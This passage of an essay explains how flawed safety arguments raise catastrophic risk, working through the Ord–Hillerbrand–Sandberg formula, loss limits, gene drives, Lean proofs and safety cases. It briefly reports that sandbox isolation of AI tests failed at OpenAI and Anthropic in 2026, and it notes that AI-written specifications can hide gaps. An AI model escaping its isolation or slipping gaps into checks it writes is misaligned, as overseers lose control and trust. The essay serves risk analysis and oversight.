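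People usually quote that risk as three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been higher than three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, describes the same article but gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, and as the result of a calculation. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the first figure implies about 7,000 expected deaths and the second about 770. The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

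A calculation like the one in LA-602 shows that the reaction dies out if the physics is right. It can't produce either figure, because any probability has to come from a judgment about how likely the physics is to be wrong.

### When the safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this judgment:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

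A safety report supplies only the first of these four quantities. Suppose it claims a risk of one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is one in 10,000 if it does, then

P(disaster) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7

which is about 100 times the claimed risk. The table shows what happens when we change one figure at a time.

| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
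|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Lowering the claimed risk a thousandfold barely changes the total risk, whereas checking the argument better changes it a lot. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Even with that figure, the total would still be one in 10 million if the chance of a flaw and the risk if flawed stayed the same.

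A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock. Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model, but they rely on the lithium-7 explanation, which Bates and Chadwick have since rejected.

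The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One analysis of whether the Brookhaven collider could make a strangelet used about 30 steps to bound the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the claimed risk.

Separate arguments help, as long as they don't share a flaw. Giddings and Mangano argue that black holes evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their electric charge and so stop in the Earth or the Sun, and that if neither were true, they would have destroyed dense stars. If each argument has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But Giddings and Mangano acknowledge that the first two depend on similar principles of quantum physics. If those two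 always fail together, the chance rises to one in 10,000.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent for the LHC to be acceptable, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. They argued that the same reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of a plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

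Bounding the worst case with theory usually requires more understanding than bounding it with a natural record, but it doesn't always require understanding the artifact completely. An engineer who knows what materials are in an AI-designed battery can calculate the most heat it could release without knowing why the design works so well. There is no comparably simple calculation for how far a new organism could spread.

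### Limits on the possible loss

A designer can also limit the loss directly. For example, a program that pays bills could use an account with only $10,000 in it. The bank enforces this limit, so it holds even if nobody understands the program. But people still have to think of other ways the program could do harm, such as leaking customers' records. Limits on separate copies also add up, so 10,000 copies with $10,000 each could lose $100 million if they all had the same fault.

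The people in Yudkowsky's example who receive the design for an air conditioner could limit fire damage by running the machine in an empty stone barn. But they would not know that it contained a gas, so if the refrigerant were poisonous, as it was in early refrigerators, they would not know to stay out of the barn.

A limit can also fail, and the formula for flawed arguments applies here too. Suppose a $1 million limit holds with 99.9 percent probability, but the loss could reach $10 billion if it fails. The average worst loss is then about $11 million, of which $10 million comes from the 0.1 percent chance of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on this kind of limit when they isolated their tests, and in 2026 the isolation failed at both companies.

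Limits are harder to build into something that reproduces. An ordinary gene drive can keep spreading, but biologists have designed "daisy-chain" drives that eventually stop. Such a drive might have three parts, A, B and C. C makes B spread and B makes A spread, but nothing makes C spread. If C reduces an animal's reproduction by 10 percent, the share of animals carrying C falls by about 90 percent in 22 generations. B then stops spreading and gradually disappears, followed by A.

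This fails if a rare error moves the DNA that makes B spread from C into B itself. B would then drive its own spread and might never run out. If the error happens in one insect in a billion, and 100 million insects carry the drive in each of 20 generations, the chance of at least one error is 86 percent. Biologists can make the error less likely by giving the parts very different DNA sequences. But by the rule of three, they would have to check 3 billion insects and find no errors to show that the rate is below one in a billion.

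### Machine-checked proofs

People can sometimes prove that a limit on software will hold. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step so people don't have to. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

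People do have to understand the specification, the exact statement that the proof establishes. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. These two requirements are much easier to read than a long program, but a reader has to notice if the second is missing. If an AI writes both the proof and the specification, and nobody reads the specification carefully, the proof may be correct but useless.

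A proof can also rest on assumptions that don't hold for a real computer. A common method for searching a sorted list finds the middle by adding two positions and dividing by two. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof that this method works, but he assumed in the proof that positions were whole numbers of unlimited size. Many programs store them in a fixed amount of space, so in a list of more than about a billion items the sum could become too large and turn negative. Ord and colleagues mention that Java's standard version contained a bug affecting very large lists, which people found only after nine years.

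Nobody knows how to write the specification for a molecule or an organism. "Harmless to people" is not a mathematical statement, and making it one would require an extremely good model of the human body. Even for programs, the most useful proofs may be about limits, such as never sending more than $10,000 or never deleting a file the program did not create. People can understand these limits without understanding the rest of the program.

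### Safety cases

Developers can combine all these kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. Typically the developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the bill-paying program, the smaller claims might be that it can't spend more than $10,000 or read customers' records, and that its owners can restore anything it deletes.

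Unlike trial and revert, a safety case has to persuade people before anyone deploys the system. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) until it had "more evidence of alignment". It also kept many other jobs on hold until they met a stricter security standard.

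OpenAI planned to get some of this evidence from smaller training runs, so its argument still depended on trials and on how well their results would apply to the large run. It restarted the large run on 28 August. A rule requiring a safety case before any large training run could continue would be stricter, but it would have the same weakness if the evidence came mainly from smaller runs.

A detailed safety case can also look stronger than it is. If 30 claims must all be true and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 26 percent. The developer who writes the case usually wants to go ahead, which makes a false claim easier to overlook. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each repeatedly criticise the other's work. If the evidence is too technical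 for people to follow, both teams may need help from AI systems, preferably different models.
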